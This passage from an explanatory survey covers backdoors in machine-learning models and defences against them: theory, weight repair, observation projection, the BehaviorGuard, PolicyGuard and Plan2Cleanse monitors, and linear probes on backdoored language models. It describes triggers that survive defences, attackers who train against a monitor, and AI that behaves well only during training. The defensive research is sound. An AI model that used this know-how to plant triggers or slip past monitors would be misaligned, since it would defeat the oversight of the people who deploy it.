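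The attacker must not know the trigger when choosing $f$. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already gives an unusual output on the trigger and change that output to a normal one. For example, if each function in the class answers "yes" to exactly one input, the attacker could choose an $f$ that answers "yes" to the trigger, then move the "yes" to another random input. The defender would see an ordinary member of the class.

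With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $d$ is the class's VC dimension and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For example, a rule that says "yes" to every number above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. It can give a single number either label, but can't say "yes" to a smaller number and "no" to a larger one.

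The defender wins by learning a replacement from the suspect function's answers. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on about 200,000 random inputs and uses them to predict the answer on the input being tested. The chance that the sample includes any altered answer is at most one in five. If it includes none, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger. The proof shows that the defender has at least about a 98.5% chance of winning.

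A rare trigger therefore helps the defender, although it makes a backdoor harder to find by testing. But the VC dimension of neural networks tends to grow with the number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers. The general method also takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues then limit the defender to efficient methods. If an efficient program can learn any function in a class from random examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. Some classes that no efficient program can learn also have an efficient defence. In a class of random functions, for example, any two typically disagree on about half of all inputs, so defence is trivial because an attacker has no nearby function to switch to.

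Efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class of programs, if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random, flips its output on the trigger and obfuscates the result. No efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing. A defender who had the secret key used to build the original function could succeed easily, so information about how a model was made could make an otherwise infeasible defence feasible.

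Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are much easier to defend when all inputs are equally likely. A backdoor that changes the answer on very few inputs needs a long path of questions. A path of 20 different questions applies to about one input in a million. The defender can follow a suspect input through the tree and reject it if its path is unusually long, which takes no more time than using the tree once.

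Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the model reached its answer, and they know of few others. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that would defeat one obvious attempt at such a defence. On the trigger, every component of the formula receives a combination of values that it also receives on at least one in eight random inputs, so no component behaves unusually.

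The results also depend on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that learns to behave well only when it seems to be in training, and that system's trigger would not be random. They also find it unsatisfying to defend against such a system by training a replacement, since a similar learning process would have produced the problem.

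### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. They compare this to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, with results wrapping around at some limit as on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x+y$, a user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs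 produce wrong answers.

In the formal definition, a defender receives a suspect model with good average accuracy and produces a clean one. The defence is secure if the clean model is essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy with a few trustworthy labelled examples. The other condition is an assumption that the task's correct answers follow a suitably simple pattern.

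One theorem covers tasks with yes-or-no inputs where a limited number of strong patterns determine the answer, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength from trustworthy data. For some of these tasks, this method is much faster than any known way of learning from random examples alone.

However, the theorem requires the suspect model to be extremely accurate. For a task with 100 yes-or-no inputs and a decision tree about seven questions deep, the model's error rate must be below roughly three in a million. The photograph classifiers in earlier sections misclassified several per cent of their test images.

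Another theorem covers tasks where the answer is close to a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs. To get a trustworthy answer for a particular input, the defender draws a random line through it and picks two points on the line that each look like an ordinary random input. The defender runs the suspect model on both points and extends a straight line through the two outputs to estimate the answer at the original input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

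The attacker may have corrupted the model's answers on the chosen input and everything near it, but can't predict which distant points the defender will use. Using distant points therefore has an advantage over averaging with noise, which fails if the attacker has corrupted the whole neighbourhood.

This method needs no labelled data, but it magnifies errors. With $n$ input numbers, the suspect model must be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs to guarantee an answer within $\delta$. For a model that estimates house prices from 50 facts, guaranteeing an answer within \$10,000 would require the model to be within \$10 on most houses. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the guaranteed range. When some labelled data is available and the noise in the correct answers is random and harmless, an improved version magnifies errors less and prevents the attacker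 from shifting the average answer. A similar method works for polynomials, but the errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that no such method can help with every task. If the correct answers have no pattern, querying other inputs reveals nothing about the one that matters, so the defender might as well collect data and train a new model. Their theorems assume that inputs are spread evenly over a simple set of possibilities, but real photographs and sentences are not.

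### Do the theorems describe a practical threat?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. This conclusion is hard to avoid for a buyer who can only query the model, because the signature construction works with any classifier and requires only a standard assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider the construction simple enough to be a plausible practical attack.

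A buyer who has the weights is in a better position, because each white-box theorem so far depends on something the buyer could look for or refuse. The cosine and deep-network constructions need a random layer that training does not change, and the language-model construction needs obfuscation. The theorems also have little bearing on an attacker who only poisons training data. The 2022 paper suggests that data poisoning probably leaves detectable traces, because methods such as spectral signatures can find them. No attacker is known to have used even an ordinary backdoor in a model's weights against a real victim.

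To show that detection is hopeless for buyers who have the weights, researchers would need an undetectable backdoor that works with the training developers normally use, in which every layer changes. The key would have to let the trainer do something outsiders can't, at realistic model sizes. The backdoor would also have to survive fine-tuning, and the attacker would have to be able to deliver the trigger. Bogdanov and colleagues have given the trainer an advantage over outsiders and extended this result to deep networks, but they have not met the other requirements.

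Showing that the theorems are mainly of academic interest would require a proof that some efficient method catches or neutralises every backdoor in a realistic class of neural networks. Catching more of the backdoors that researchers already know how to make would not be enough. The existing guarantees cover much simpler functions. Even for data poisoning, *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reported that no existing defence was known to have both a guaranteed detection rate and a polynomial running time. Without a proof for realistic networks, a clean scan can make a simple or careless backdoor less likely, but it can't rule out one planted by a skilled trainer.

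## Can a suspect model be repaired, or watched while it runs?

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor may still need to use the model. They can change the weights to try to remove any backdoor, clean each input before it reaches the model, or watch the model as it runs and step in when something looks wrong. The buyer can do any of these without knowing whether a backdoor exists, but changing the weights may damage a model that had no backdoor.

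### Repairing the weights

Pruning removes neurons that seem to contribute to the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their road-sign network that fired only when the sticker was present, which would be obvious candidates for removal. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to find such neurons indirectly. One method reconstructs a likely trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, and removes the neurons it activates. Another removes neurons that activate little on clean images. If a neuron helps to recognise both stickers and the edges of signs, removing it also lowers accuracy.

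Retraining on clean data keeps every neuron and relies on training to overwrite the backdoor. The loss formula for poisoned training suggests why this can fail. With no triggered examples in the data, $\rho$ is zero and the triggered term disappears. Nothing in the loss then directly changes how the network reacts to the trigger, so the backdoor fades only if the weights it uses happen to change for other reasons. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training that never included the trigger.

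Selective Amnesia (SEAM), a method from the TrojAI programme, forces the weights to change by first training the network on clean images with random labels, which makes it forget both its proper task and the backdoor. It then trains the network on a small set of correctly labelled images, which restores the task but not the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call SEAM promising, along with a method that replaces the final layer with a fixed random one and retrains the rest of the network to fit it.

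Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. To repair a model, a defender can retrain a copy of it on clean data, then train the original, as the student, to match the copy's internal activity. One version of this method, NAD, needs only 5% of the clean training data, but it failed to remove the *BadBone* backdoor.

### What removal costs

TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity, which combines the drop in attack success rate (ASR) with the accuracy that the model keeps:

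$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score. Suppose a repair cuts attack success from 98% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 85%. Its fidelity is $0.90\times0.89\approx0.80$. A repair that removes the backdoor completely but cuts accuracy to 76% also scores 0.80. A hospital and the operator of a spam filter might choose differently between the two, and Reese and colleagues leave that decision to the user.

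The table compares pruning with two methods that don't change the weights, tested on TrojAI's image classifiers. One method rejects suspicious images, and the other corrects the network's internal activity while it processes an image.

| Defence | Attack success that remains | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
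| Rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning did the most harm to clean classifiers, leaving them right about half the time. The other two methods did much better, but they were trained on 144 backdoored and 144 clean road-sign classifiers, with examples of triggered images. A buyer with one suspect model rarely has comparable data. Elsewhere, the report also gives the best method's fidelity as 0.94.

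Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still unsolved. Repair can make a backdoor less effective, but a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can measure how much accuracy the model lost in the repair, but can't measure the attack success rate and so can't tell how well the repair worked.

### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

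Cleaning the inputs avoids this damage to the weights. One TrojAI team blurred each image slightly, because many triggers consist of sharp, fine detail. Blurring would do little against a trigger such as a sepia tint, which has no fine detail.

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for cleaning backdoored policies that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The defender runs the policy in a trusted environment, records its observations and finds the directions in which they vary. These directions span the "safe subspace". When the policy is deployed, the defender projects every observation onto this subspace, which removes any part that never occurs in clean play.

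Suppose a robot has three sensors and the third always reads 0 in clean runs. The safe subspace consists of the first two readings. If an attacker activates the backdoor by setting the third sensor to 5, the projection sets it back to 0 before the policy receives it. In general, if the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the safe directions, the policy receives $UU^\top s$ instead of the observation $s$. When the attacker adds a trigger $\delta$ that lies entirely outside the subspace,

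$$UU^\top(s+\delta)=UU^\top s+UU^\top\delta=s+0=s$$

The policy then behaves as if the trigger were absent. The defender has to estimate the subspace from a limited number of observations, so the guarantee depends on how many there are. Bharti and colleagues prove that the cleaned policy's expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, even when the attacker uses the trigger, if the number of clean interactions is of the order of

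$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}$$

where $D$ is how many numbers make up an observation. With a discount factor of 0.99, $(1-\gamma)^4$ is $10^{-8}$. For observations of 28,000 numbers and $\epsilon=1$, the formula gives nearly three trillion interactions, before an unstated constant. In practice the method can work with far less. In Breakout, it neutralised a white square in the corner of the screen using 32,768 clean observations.

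*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the projection to agents that control mobile phone networks. The defender collects clean observations in a controlled test cell before the agent goes live. The default was 2,048 observations, but eight were enough to restore performance fully. Eight observations span at most eight directions, so the readings that mattered to this agent must have varied in very few ways, which is the easiest case for a projection.

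### Triggers that survive the projection

The guarantee requires the trigger to lie outside the safe subspace, but an in-distribution trigger lies inside it. Suppose the robot's trigger is a reading of 3 on the first sensor and 7 on the second. Both sensors vary in clean runs, so the projection leaves this combination unchanged, however rare it is.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested this in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. Their Breakout trigger was a missing tile in the wall at the top of the screen. Tiles disappear throughout normal play, but the game's rules would not produce this particular gap. The projection removed the white square but left the missing tile, and the agent's score did not recover. Collecting more clean observations didn't help, and changing the number of safe directions made little difference. The cleaning also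 took several days, longer than it took to train the agent.

A planted mark can also survive if the attacker knows about the defence. Rathbun and colleagues point out that the attacker can run the same projection and train the agent to respond to whatever remains of the trigger. They did this with Q-Incept on Q*bert, where a large mark was still visible in the corner of the screen after cleaning.

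### Watching a policy's neurons

A trigger that looks ordinary on the screen may still produce unusual activity inside the network, because the network has learned to react to it. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis looked for such activity using a version of the LavaWorld puzzle, with the cross of lava from Ashcraft and Karra's experiments as the trigger. They recorded how strongly 256 neurons in the policy responded, and found that many responded differently when the cross was in view than when the goal was in view.

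Their detector learns what is normal without triggered examples. It records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and finds a normal range for each neuron, for instance from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. During use, it counts how many readings fall outside their ranges and flags the episode if the count exceeds a threshold. The best version caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it.

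Those figures are probably optimistic. The researchers tried 720 combinations, from nine ranges with 80 thresholds each, and picked the best by testing them on triggered episodes. A defender who has never seen the trigger has to choose a combination without such episodes. The test also covered only one trigger in one small environment. Still, the method detected a trigger of the kind that the projection missed.

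### BehaviorGuard: drift in the actions

Watching the output instead of the neurons means that a monitor doesn't need access to the network's interior. Yu and colleagues built BehaviorGuard on the observation that backdoored policies tend to choose actions with slightly different probabilities from clean ones, even when no trigger is present. It measures this drift at each step $t$ by

$$\text{drift}_t=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

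where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose a vacuum cleaner normally goes forward with probability 0.70 (standard deviation 0.10), turns with 0.20 (0.05) and docks with 0.10 (0.05). If the probabilities change to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the drift is $\frac12(4+16+0)=10$.

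BehaviorGuard scores a whole run by combining its average drift with the share of steps whose drift is rare in clean runs. It flags a run that scores higher than 95% of clean ones, so about one clean run in twenty will raise a false alarm. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.90 on all four Atari games tested.

BehaviorGuard also corrects the policy during use. After five high-drift steps in a row, it replaces the policy's action half the time with the action most common at the same point in clean runs. The table shows scores with the trigger present, except in the first row. The Atari agents had TrojDRL backdoors, and the agents in the last two columns had BACKDOORL backdoors, which an opponent triggers by its movements.

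| Defence | Breakout | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Runner against blocker: wins | Race, four-legged bodies: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no trigger | 445 | 722 | 1,663 | 48.7% | 49.9% |
| None | 33 | 114 | 141 | 18.3% | 18.8% |
| Retraining | 309 | 752 | – | 27.7% | 37.4% |
| Projection | 221 | 429 | 825 | – | – |
| BIRD | 404 | 653 | 1,631 | 43.6% | 42.4% |
| SHINE | 571 | 952 | – | 47.2% | 45.2% |
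| BehaviorGuard | 518 | 783 | 1,656 | 47.8% | 49.7% |

BIRD and SHINE reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy, so they work best when the trigger is easy to reconstruct. Against a limited-reward attack such as Q-Incept, SHINE recovered 72% of the lost performance and BIRD 64%, while BehaviorGuard recovered all of it. BehaviorGuard was also faster, taking 35 minutes for setup and 1,000 test episodes, compared with 6.75 hours for SHINE.

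In Breakout, the corrected agent scored at least as well as it had without the trigger. This is hard to explain, because the replacement actions follow a fixed schedule that ignores where the ball is. The schedule may suit a game that unfolds in much the same way each time, and it would probably do worse in a changing environment.

BehaviorGuard depends on a clean reference. A buyer can notice a sudden change by recording how the suspect policy behaves without the trigger. Detecting a backdoor before anyone activates it also requires knowing how a clean policy would behave, and someone who has downloaded a single policy may have no clean one to compare it with. Two clean policies can also differ. For example, two vacuum cleaners may pass the table on different sides. Yu and colleagues say the reference may need updating when opponents or policies change. They have not tested an attacker who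 trains the policy to keep its drift low.

### PolicyGuard: judging each step

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) assumes a defender who can see only what the agent observes and does, not its weights or action probabilities. The defender first records 20,000 episodes of the suspect agent in a clean environment. PolicyGuard then scores each new step by how much it differs from those records.

It measures unfamiliarity with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty along with each prediction. The uncertainty is low near examples the model has seen and high far from them. In the simplest case, with one stored example $z$ and no noise, the uncertainty at a new point $x$ is

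$$1-k(x,z)^2$$

where $k$ measures similarity, from 0 for unrelated points to 1 for identical ones. A step with a similarity of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.19, and one with a similarity of 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.99.

A step may be normal in one context and strange in another, so PolicyGuard uses a recurrent network to summarise the episode. That network takes a complete episode as input, but a monitor has only the steps so far. PolicyGuard therefore completes the episode with endings from recorded clean episodes. It calculates the uncertainty of the current step with each ending and averages the middle half of the results. It worked best with more than 64 endings.

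Guo and Huang tested it on three Atari games with TrojDRL patches and four two-player games with BACKDOORL triggers. They also tested it on backdoors outside the trained network. The supplier hides a second policy beside the normal one, and a line of ordinary code switches to it when the trigger appears. A customer who can only query the agent would not see that code. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for telling triggered steps from normal ones.

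| Detector | Patch, trained in | Opponent's moves, trained in | Patch, separate policy | Opponent's moves, separate policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | – | 0.476 | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | – | 0.500 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |

STRIP, which mixes other images into the input and checks whether the output stays suspiciously constant, was better at finding patch triggers trained into the model. But it needs the action probabilities, and it did no better than guessing when the backdoor was a separate policy. SHINE also worked in that case, but it needs the complete episode before it can evaluate any step, so it can't prevent the action.

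PolicyGuard is not accurate enough to act alone as a monitor. Against Q-Incept, it caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps. An ordinary run of 200 steps would therefore raise about 20 false alarms, and handing control to a person each time would make the agent useless.

Unlike Yu and colleagues, Guo and Huang tested an attacker who tries to avoid detection. This attacker adjusted the malicious actions until PolicyGuard rated them no more surprising than normal ones, then trained the backdoor on them. The agent did not learn the backdoor until the poisoning rate exceeded 40%, and by then it played noticeably worse and its triggered actions looked unfamiliar again. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one evasion method in two games.

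PolicyGuard also relies on the clean environment being free of the trigger, which can fail for in-distribution triggers. The three-square trigger in Colorful Memory would appear about 93 times in 20,000 episodes, so PolicyGuard might learn the agent's mistakes as normal behaviour.

### Plan2Cleanse: searching for a way to make the policy fail

A defender with a simulator can search for the trigger before deploying the policy. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats this search as a planning problem. The defender plays the attacker's part, such as the opponent in a race, and looks for a sequence of moves that makes the suspect policy perform as badly as possible. Each sequence is scored by the negative of the policy's discounted reward.

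The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves, simulates what follows from each and spends more time on the branches that look promising. A simulated body's moves are continuous, so the search can't list them all. It sometimes tries a random move and otherwise tries one close to the best found so far. Finally, it replays the best sequences to check that they reliably make the policy fail.

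Chen and colleagues compared it with random search and PolicyCleanse, which trains a second policy to provoke failures. They tested all three methods on two races and a simulated phone network, where the trigger is a malicious phone's behaviour. The table shows how often each method found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
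| Race, two-legged bodies | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Race, four-legged bodies | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in policies without a backdoor. In the four-legged race, random search did about as well as PolicyCleanse, so finding a trigger there is by itself only weak evidence that a search method is good.

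During use, Plan2Cleanse compares the opponent's moves with the sequences it found. If a move comes close to one of them, it replaces the policy's choice by searching for an action that leads to a good outcome over the next few steps. In the two-legged race, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse and 47.0% for a clean agent. The higher win rate than the clean agent's suggests that some of the gain comes from looking ahead in a simulator, which would help any agent. In the four-legged race, Plan2Cleanse won 31.3% of games, fewer than the 40.3% for PolicyCleanse.

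On Pong and Breakout with patches, Plan2Cleanse did about as well as the projection defence. In this comparison, the projection lowered the Breakout score without the trigger by only 6%, but in tests by Yu and colleagues it halved it. Chen and colleagues tried to include SHINE but could not reproduce its published performance, even with its first author's help. Results for these defences evidently depend heavily on how researchers set them up.

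Plan2Cleanse works without clean data or access to the weights, but it needs a simulator good enough to predict a few steps ahead. Choosing one replacement action took 2,000 simulated steps in both races. In the phone network it took only 50 steps, which ran in about 26 milliseconds, fast enough for that task.

The search also works only if failures affect the score. It would miss the backdoored car in *PNAct*, which drives through a hazard and still earns its full reward, unless the defender also scored the danger. Chen and colleagues allow for such extra signals, but the defender has to think of them in advance. They acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. A pattern of nine wall colours would be especially hard to find if getting eight of them right had no visible effect, because nothing would guide the search towards the ninth.

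### Linear probes in language models

Before a language model writes anything, its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, may show that it is about to misbehave. A linear probe tests for this by measuring how far the activations point in a particular direction.

In 2024, Anthropic tested such probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers asked a backdoored model whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" filled in and once with "yes". They recorded the activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other:

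$$d=a_{\text{no}}-a_{\text{yes}}$$

For any new prompt with activations $a$, the probe's score is the dot product $d\cdot a$. The researchers built the probe from this one pair of texts, without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 for identifying prompts that would make the model write insecure code.

They also checked whether the result depended on the backdoor and on the choice of probe. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe found no difference between the prompts. Random directions were usually poor probes, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, scored up to 0.987. The backdoor had apparently left a signal strong enough for many directions to detect. In the model's middle layers, the 2024 date clearly separated coding prompts but hardly affected other prompts, so the signal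 reflected the coming misbehaviour more than the date.

Anthropic warns that the signal may be strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. It could be weaker if an attacker inserted one differently. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the test model may be too simple.

TrojAI's results support that concern. Reese and colleagues describe probes for backdoors in 40 language models, each with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response. For each backdoor, the testers took the average activations on triggered texts that produced the response, subtracted the average on other texts, and tried the resulting probe at every layer. The best layer's ROC-AUC averaged 0.935. It was 0.998 when training had placed the response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when training had placed the response anywhere later in the text.

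Part of that drop may come from the test itself, which counted a backdoor as active only if the response appeared within 50 tokens. If the model starts its response at an unpredictable point, a probe at the end of the trigger cannot predict exactly which texts will produce it in time. But a delay, which an attacker can easily add, also reduces the need for the model to prepare the response at once.

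The testers trained these probes on examples that contained the real trigger. A defender rarely has such examples, and one who did could filter out the trigger. So 0.865 is better read as a measure of how well the probes detect a delayed backdoor when the trigger is already known. Anthropic's probes don't need examples of the trigger, but nobody has shown that they work equally well on delayed responses.

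The testers also looked for traces of a backdoor with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of simpler features. They compared the features active on text with and without the trigger word, in one backdoored question-answering model and one clean one. Even though they knew the trigger, they found no feature they could link to it.

### When one action is enough

A monitor that reacts to behaviour may raise its alarm after the harm is done. BehaviorGuard's five-step wait is acceptable in Breakout, where the backdoored agents in *TrojDRL* took about 24 screens to lose a life. The same wait would not prevent the harm from a coding agent whose first triggered action gives an attacker control of the computer. PolicyGuard and linear probes can in principle stop an action before it takes effect, but PolicyGuard missed at least a fifth of the triggered steps in its Q-Incept tests.

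Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from actions that a monitor misses. A coding agent that can connect only to approved sites can't download a program from an attacker's server. An assistant that must ask a person before sending an e-mail can't secretly e-mail a conversation to an outsider. These limits apply even when no one suspects a backdoor or knows the trigger.

But permissions can't block an action that the job requires. A factory arm has to be able to open its gripper, so it can still drop what it is carrying, and a coding agent that is allowed to edit a program can still write a security flaw into it.
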